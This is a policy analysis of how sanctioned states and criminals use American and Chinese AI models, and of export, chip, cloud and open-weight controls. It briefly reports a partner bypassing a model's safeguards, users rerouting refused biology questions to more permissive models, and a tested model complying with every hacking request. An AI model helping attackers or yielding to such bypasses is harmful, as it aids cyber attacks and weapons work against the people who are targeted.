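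CrowdStrike published the findings of its investigation on 7 October. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), CrowdStrike found that the attacker combined ARTEX, a Chinese tool for testing network security, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model from xAI. The attacker appears to have used DeepSeek for most of the work, according to *금융권 해커, 중국 광둥성 26세 추정…홍콩 서버·딥시크 활용* (권, 2026). The list of models does not show whether the attacker ran the Chinese ones on private hardware or paid for a hosted service.

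Press accounts differ on Claude's role. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the attacker used Claude, while Lee reports that the other models ran in Claude Code sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's program for directing an AI model on programming work. Users can connect it to other companies' models, so its use does not prove that the attacker used Claude.

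No sanctioned state has a known connection to the breaches. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had not identified the hacker but thought they were probably a Chinese speaker. Lee says the likely motive was money. 권 reports that the clues pointed to a possible suspect, a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong. On 8 October, police were still examining whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

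An early assessment like this could change, because attackers can plant false clues and North Korean hackers also steal for money. Investigators may never settle the question. According to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026), South Korean financial companies had reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and the authorities had identified the attackers in only two.

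If one financially motivated hacker carried out these breaches mainly with models that anyone can download, a sanctioned state's hacking unit could presumably do at least as much against similar targets.

### Where the cases fall on the scale

| Case | Model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 malware in Ukraine | Qwen2.5-Coder | Confirmed state use, if CERT-UA's attribution is right |
| Midnight Blizzard espionage | Claude | Confirmed state use, if Anthropic's attribution is right |
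| Iranian propaganda offices and surveillance units | Claude | Confirmed state use |
| Research on US naval forces | Claude | State-linked use (Iran) |
| Russian state media and procurement | Claude | State-linked use |
| Weapons cell in Yemen | Claude | Use by an armed group or its supporters |
| North Korean job fraud and phishing | Claude, ChatGPT | State-linked use |
| T-Bank and Yandex products | Qwen | Company use, with loose links to the state |
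| DeepSeek's chatbot in Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria | DeepSeek, as a hosted service | Public use |
| Russian-language hacker forums | GLM-5.2 | Public use, by criminals |
| Iran's closed networks | Unnamed open-source and local models | Inference, based on analysts' accounts |
| Iranian officials' claims about weapons | Unnamed | Inference |
| South Korean bank breaches | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Grok | No link to a sanctioned state |

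### Why most known cases involve American models

One explanation is that sanctioned users prefer American models because they are better. Another is that American companies report what they see on their own services, while nobody can report on the use of a self-hosted model. Anthropic's cases fit both explanations.

Outsiders know only how many cases Anthropic reports, so they cannot work out how popular Claude is among groups in sanctioned states. If N of these groups use AI, a share s of them use Claude, and Anthropic catches a fraction d of those, it will report about N × s × d cases. Assuming it catches half, Anthropic would report twelve cases if 30 groups use AI and 80% of them use Claude (30 × 0.8 × 0.5), but also if 240 groups use AI and only 10% of them use Claude (240 × 0.1 × 0.5).

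Evidence from victims rarely shows which model hackers used. Sometimes the style of malware suggests that a model wrote part of it, as when the security company Group-IB found emojis in code from the Iranian group MuddyWater. The APT28 malware was unusual because it contacted a named model while it ran. If the hackers had instead used Qwen on their own server to write the malware in advance, CERT-UA might never have learned that they used it.

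People appear to value Claude enough to make an effort to get access. Anthropic describes a market in stolen accounts and unauthorised resale, and one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold "Claude" access but secretly connected customers to a different model. The group would have had little reason to use Claude's name if customers were equally happy with a free model.

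Convenience may explain the choice of model as much as quality does. An Iranian hacker who wrote malware and phishing pages with Claude used free accounts. Opening one takes a foreign phone number and a few minutes, which is much easier than self-hosting a large model. Iran's own AI platform also had problems after the April air strikes.

Anthropic's cases began in December 2025, about six months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. For most of that time, the strongest open-weight models of 2026 did not exist, so a group that chose Claude in January might choose differently now.

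Some users have already combined closed and self-hosted models. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on the agency's premises with a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and acknowledges that this did not affect the platform. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to help write software, then connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Neither Mali nor China is under a broad embargo, but a ministry in Tehran could divide the work in the same way, using the best closed model it could reach for development and a model it controlled for secret daily operations.

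Refusals can also drive users to other models. Anthropic found a service for life scientists in regions where it does not sell Claude. The operators rerouted sensitive biology questions from Claude to more permissive models. Anthropic does not name the country, and the replacement models may not have been open-weight.

Selection bias probably explains much of the imbalance in the public record, but not why these users went to the trouble of reaching Claude when they could have downloaded a model. They probably chose it for some mixture of quality and convenience.

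### Could an open-weight model have done the work?

The reported tasks can be compared with what Chinese open-weight models have done in tests.

| Reported task | Would a leading open-weight model of late 2026 do? |
|---|---|
| Propaganda and translation | Yes |
| Sorting social media posts | Yes |
| Procurement letters and tender documents | Yes |
| Gathering public information on ships | Probably |
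| Surveillance software and phishing pages | Probably, with more checking by programmers |
| Long espionage campaigns | In part |
| Guidance software for weapons | Unclear |

Office tasks are the easiest to move to a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, and people were already using weaker models to write convincing posts and business letters. The quality of DeepSeek's Persian is less certain, but an Iranian propaganda office has plenty of staff who can correct the text.

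Volume is not much of an obstacle either. Assuming 100 tokens per tweet, the Iranian unit's collection of 155,216 tweets would come to about 15.5 million tokens. Processing it once would cost about $47 at the hosted price of Kimi K3, or just the cost of electricity using a small model on a single graphics card.

Gathering public information on naval forces mostly takes search tools and short programs. A model can organise what it finds, but it cannot locate a ship whose position nobody has published. The better model would save time and make fewer mistakes in matching names and places, but it would not change what information was available.

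Surveillance software is mostly ordinary programming. With Chinese models, which are weaker on long programming projects, the Iranian units would probably have needed more time and more skilled people, but they would have had fewer requests refused.

Espionage is harder to judge because the Russian campaign combined many kinds of work. An open-weight model could write the phishing emails and sort the stolen files. GLM-5.3 is also good at building exploits, but it failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, so its operators would probably have to step in more often. Midnight Blizzard has experienced hackers who can do that, but a less skilled group might not cope. The security company HarfangLab, which studied a campaign against Iranian activists, concluded that AI had not made up for the attackers' lack of deep technical understanding.

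Public tests offer little guidance on weapons software. Anthropic has built evaluations of conventional weapons work and reports that models are making steady progress on simulated tasks. Even with a model that scores well in simulation, a group would still have to obtain parts, assemble them correctly and test the result. The Yemeni group's rocket test seems to have failed even with Claude's help, so having to use a somewhat weaker model might not have been its main problem.

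### Military AI without a large language model

Much of the AI that armies use on the battlefield is very different from models like Claude or GLM-5.3. A drone that recognises vehicles needs a vision model, which takes in camera images and marks the objects it has learned to recognise. Widely used models of this kind have between about 3 million and 70 million weights. The largest of these takes up roughly 140 megabytes at two bytes per weight, about a five-thousandth of the space GLM-5.2 needs at one byte per weight. It can run on a small computer inside the drone, so it doesn't need a connection to a data centre, which could be slow or jammed.

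Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found such a computer, with an Nvidia processor, in Russia's V2U attack drone. Recorded Future considers the transfer of Russian drone technology to Iran a continuing threat, and thinks Russian support made it more likely that AI-assisted tactics from the war in Ukraine contributed to Iranian drone attacks. It also lists FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, among the tools of repression inside Iran, and says AI surveillance probably helped the government crush the protests of January 2026.

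In one of Anthropic's Russian cases, a small team of freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets without human approval. They trained the vision model themselves on footage of combat in Ukraine, using a rented graphics processor, and planned to put a small language model on board to decide when to attack, observe or return. The team claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. It had tested the software only in simulation and on circuit boards.

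Claude saved the team programming time, but the drones would not have needed it in flight. Their makers would still have needed cameras, small processors and training footage, and another free language model from China would not have supplied any of these.

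## What governments can still control

Governments can still influence which models are released next, how many chips a sanctioned state can get to run models, and how well that state's targets are defended, but they cannot recall a model the state has already copied. Most measures available to the US government bind American companies and their customers, and only the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights.

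| Measure | Whom it binds | Main cost | Effect on a state that already has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding US models | US companies and their foreign customers | Lost sales and trust among allies | None on its copy, but fewer chances to reach a better model through false accounts |
| Export controls on weights | Holders of unpublished weights under US jurisdiction | Obstacles to employing foreign staff | None |
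| Chip controls | Makers, dealers and buyers of US-designed chips | Lost sales | Limits how many copies it can run |
| Cloud controls | Companies that rent out such chips | Checks on every customer | Makes extra capacity harder to rent |
| Restricting Chinese models in the US | American users and hosts | Dearer or weaker models for US businesses | None |
| Limiting distillation | Customers of US models | More account checks | None on its copy, but later models may be weaker or slower to arrive |
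| Chinese limits on open releases | Chinese developers | Lost influence and users abroad | None on its copy, but could cut off new models |

### Withholding American models

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. It was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department had not published its legal basis, but it probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's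 home country.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable that Friday could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws that evening.

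The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, and it brought Fable back. It also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

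The order changed little for sanctioned states. US law and Anthropic's own rules already excluded them, so the order could affect only people using false accounts. They could still use older Claude models.

Withholding a strong model can still give defenders more time, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview did between April and August. Anthropic gave that model to defenders and kept it from most other people. The June order, by contrast, cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 too, for two weeks.

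Critics reply that such limits mostly drive customers to Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. A July article in Lawfare argues that American attempts to keep a lead by denying access may have sped up the loss of that lead, because they pushed China to build a cheaper system and give it away. It reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

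These figures are weak evidence about the order. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before June, and the rise on OpenRouter began long before then. Price is an obvious alternative explanation for the rise. OpenRouter also attracts developers who switch easily between models, and its figures leave out large customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The argument about trust is more persuasive. A foreign company that saw two leading models become unavailable within hours has a good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) lists Washington's erratic decisions on access among the obstacles to selling American AI abroad. In the same week, the State Department was expanding Pax Silica, its programme to build a US-led supply chain for AI and chips. The order therefore mainly hurt allies and ordinary customers.

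*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. The answer changes as open-weight models catch up. Until August, no state could download a model as good as Mythos Preview at helping with exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview has achieved much less since then, but withholding newer closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, can still limit access to their capabilities.

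### Export law and published weights

US export rules generally exempt "published" technology, meaning technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Downloadable weights fit this description, so an American developer can post a model without a licence, even though someone in Tehran may download it. A Chinese developer posting from China is mostly outside US jurisdiction anyway.

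The Biden administration kept this exemption when it tried to control weights in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some models made abroad with controlled American-designed chips. But the rule left out all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Commerce Department reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. A stronger open-weight release, wherever it came from, would presumably have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

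The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also high. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so a model like Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, would reach it only after about 160 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Later training stages add to the total number of operations, but the best Chinese models of 2026 might well have stayed below the threshold even without the exemption for published weights.

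The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it.

A future rule could drop the exemption for published weights, but an article in the American law and security publication Just Security argues against this. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. The article argues that the controls would still not effectively reduce foreign risks and would do little about misuse inside the United States. A sanctioned state would need only one approved user to pass on a copy.

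Export law is hard to apply to closed models for a different reason. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for control, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers receive only answers from a model on the company's servers, never the weights, and US export rules have not traditionally treated the remote use of software as an export. The government could argue that some answers are controlled technology, for instance if they help someone develop equipment for cyber attacks. That argument would justify blocking certain answers more easily than cutting off every foreigner.

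### Chips, cloud computing and services

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. If so, the obvious candidates are chips, rented computing and hosted services. A state can keep a copied model file indefinitely, but it needs more chips to run more copies and has to replace chips that fail.

FDD, a Washington think tank that supports strict controls, wants to control chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how (FDD, 2025). It says the aim is to delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier models and to raise its costs. This goal is more modest than stopping China from training them at all, and it is a better standard for judging the policy.

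The direct effect of chip controls on a sanctioned state depends on scale. They are a poor way to stop a small hacking unit but a fairly good way to stop a government from running thousands of AI agents. Suppose enforcement stops nine of every ten chips the state tries to smuggle in. To get the eight chips in a single server, it would have to order about 80, which is expensive but possible. The imaginary ministry that needed 512 chips would have to order more than 5,000, which dealers and investigators are much more likely to notice.

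Chip export controls also affect sanctioned states indirectly, by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can use to train the models those states will use next. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls have restricted Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing competitive models. Developers can compensate with better algorithms and model designs. An August article in Just Security goes further and calls the American strategy of denial increasingly suited to "a world that no longer exists".

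This evidence suggests that chip controls cannot prevent strong Chinese releases, though they may still delay them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the controls have so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. A delay of a few months in China also delays the models available in Iran and Russia. However, some of the techniques that developers adopt to save chips, such as mixture-of-experts designs, also reduce the computation needed to run the finished model, so the controls can end up helping a state with little hardware.

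Chinese companies also get around the controls by using smuggled American-designed chips and data centres outside China, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Renting computing time abroad is attractive because the chips never enter China, so traditional controls on shipments do not cover it.

The US government took several years to address this gap. The Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models, but the rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access, a type of rule agencies use to act before they finish considering public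 comments.

Cloud controls require providers to identify their customers, including the real customer behind a shell company. These checks burden legitimate users and may persuade some to rent from Chinese companies instead. The controls affect a sanctioned state mainly when it wants more computing power than it owns. US sanctions already prohibit American providers from serving Iran, so the controls would add restrictions on foreign data centres that use American-designed chips. They would be much harder to apply to a Chinese provider using Huawei chips.

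The United States could also threaten sanctions against Chinese companies that sell hosted models to sanctioned governments. Moonshot and Alibaba have foreign customers and need foreign hardware, so they might stop serving an Iranian ministry to protect the rest of their business. The threat would not affect a ministry that downloads the model and runs it independently.

### Restricting Chinese models inside the United States

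American politicians also worry about Chinese models at home. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating American businesses' use of the models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding program Cursor. Their joint report, published in November, compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. An intelligence committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

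The committees group their recommendations under five aims:

- build American alternatives
- find out which models American organisations are running
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- impose costs on companies that copy American models illicitly
- set lasting rules and work with allies.

They also drew on a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued in September. Such advisories guide organisations but are not legally binding.

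Some officials wanted to go further. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, they suggested that the administration was about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security by experts connected with CNAS, proposed a programme of tests, standards and restrictions. The experts were concerned about the models' weak safeguards and low cost. In one set of CAISI tests, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

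The technology industry campaigned against a ban. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, draws on the history of open-source software. In the 1980s, many people thought software would improve only if companies tightly controlled their code. Software that anyone can study and change now supports most of the internet, and the US military and federal agencies depend on it. The letter presents this shared software as a source of American strength. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed restrictions, arguing that people should use open-source models if they are excellent.

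Both companies have a commercial interest in openness, since Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia sells the chips that run the models. But Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also defends openness, arguing that open systems are not inherently less secure and that rules penalising them at home would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban is a bad idea but says the industry campaign went too far. Open-weight models carry foreseeable risks even in ordinary use, so their developers should have the same duty to reduce those risks as any other company.

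The dispute makes little difference to a sanctioned state, because a law that stopped DoorDash from using Qwen would not remove any copies from Iran. Such a law might reduce Alibaba's or Moonshot's income from American hosts, but Chinese developers have other customers and other reasons to publish their weights.

Anthropic makes a similar point in its statement on open weights. Its main fear is that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for permanent military superiority or severe repression. It says this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights or whether American businesses use them. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. The argument is sound for China, which can train such a model itself. It is less convincing for Iran or North Korea, where publishing the weights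 makes a great difference because neither country has a known laboratory close to the frontier.

The committees' first aim could help sanctioned states. An American open-weight model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce American businesses' reliance on China, but Iran could download it too. The recommendation on threat information and defences is more useful against foreign attackers, because a bank that has repaired its software is better protected whether the hacker uses GLM-5.3, an American model or none at all.

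### Limiting distillation

K3's release intensified the argument over distillation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that it compressed a year of unresolved debate about AI policy into a single news cycle. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to this practice, and add that some American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

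US companies can respond by checking customers' identities more carefully, looking for accounts that ask unusual numbers of systematic questions, and sharing what they find with each other. The government can punish the developers responsible. Trade restrictions alone may not deter them, because Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Nobody knows how much these measures would slow Chinese laboratories. If the measures lengthened the lag in cyber skills from four months to six, defenders would have two more months to repair their systems before each new generation of open-weight models arrived.

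Some of the account checks that expose a distillation network could also expose the Iranian propagandists who used Claude with foreign phone numbers and hidden locations. But better checks would require honest customers to give up more privacy, and some might lose access by mistake.

### Beijing's choice

China's government could prevent the next model from becoming public, which American sanctions cannot do. So far it has mostly encouraged openness. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first appearance there since it began in 2018. Xi called for support for open source and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". At the conference, China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which many analysts see as a rival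 to Pax Silica.

Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance development and security, which Chinese policy has long treated as equally important even where they conflict. Webster disagrees with the many observers who took Xi's speech as an endorsement of open weights. The first of the four views on AI that Xi set out was about openness, but the second called for risk awareness, security and "controllability".

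Webster gives several reasons why Chinese officials have allowed open releases. The releases spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and put pressure on expensive American services. They also suit companies with too few chips, because other people can run the models on their own hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, since China already monitors its internet closely and running a top model at full capacity takes expensive equipment.

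A serious cyber attack or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen would be more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they could require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open releases. Chinese experts told Webster that because the US is ahead, it would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Officials may therefore think they can wait to see what happens there before stopping a release.

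That confidence looks risky for cyber skills. Webster asked on 17 August whether China would accept the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Before the end of the month, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to that level, and the government did not stop it. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, regulators will sometimes misjudge a model. They can later release a model they wrongly held back, but they cannot undo an open release they wrongly approved.

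On 8 July, nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might make "the same calculation as the US" once open models posed risks like those of Mythos.

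On 16 October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), from EconoTimes, adds that it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

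The draft is much narrower than a ban on open weights. AsiaOne reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that anything already public would be outside the controls. Companies exporting open-source technology would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some future open releases would need approval. A successor to GLM-5.3 is an obvious candidate, since Z.ai trained that model to find vulnerabilities. Whether it would need approval depends largely on whether officials treat finding vulnerabilities as a restricted technology or as one ability of a general model.

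Open releases continued after the draft appeared. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, and Alibaba released a small Qwen4 model in December while keeping its flagship closed. Alibaba may have done so to win customers for its cloud, which is how Webster explains an earlier decision to keep a top Qwen model closed. Whatever the reason, a sanctioned state would not have access to the flagship's weights.

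A real clampdown would hurt China's friends and many countries that are not under sanctions. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025 and that people have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that a cut-off could hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than it would hurt the Chinese industry. It interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing can shut off the supply, not a decision to do so.

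*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS, analyses what the draft could mean for these countries' control over their technology. A September article in Lawfare draws a parallel with Ethiopia, which let a Chinese supplier build its telecoms network. Ethiopia then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Downloaded weights carry less of this risk, because the supplier can't switch them off. But a country that has built its services on Qwen still depends on Alibaba for the next version.

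The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. None of this restricts open releases, but the dialogue and the channel could become a way for the US government to share evidence about a dangerous model before a Chinese company publishes it. The Chinese government has its own reasons to listen, since criminals could use the same weights against Chinese networks.

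China's draft exempts access through apps, websites and other online services. If Beijing restricted open weights but kept this exemption, Russia or Iran could still use new Chinese models as customers, but without the secrecy and independence of running their own copies. Beijing could also give the weights privately to a favoured government. A state that got no such deal would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro and any other models it had already copied, but it would be using them against defenders with newer ones.
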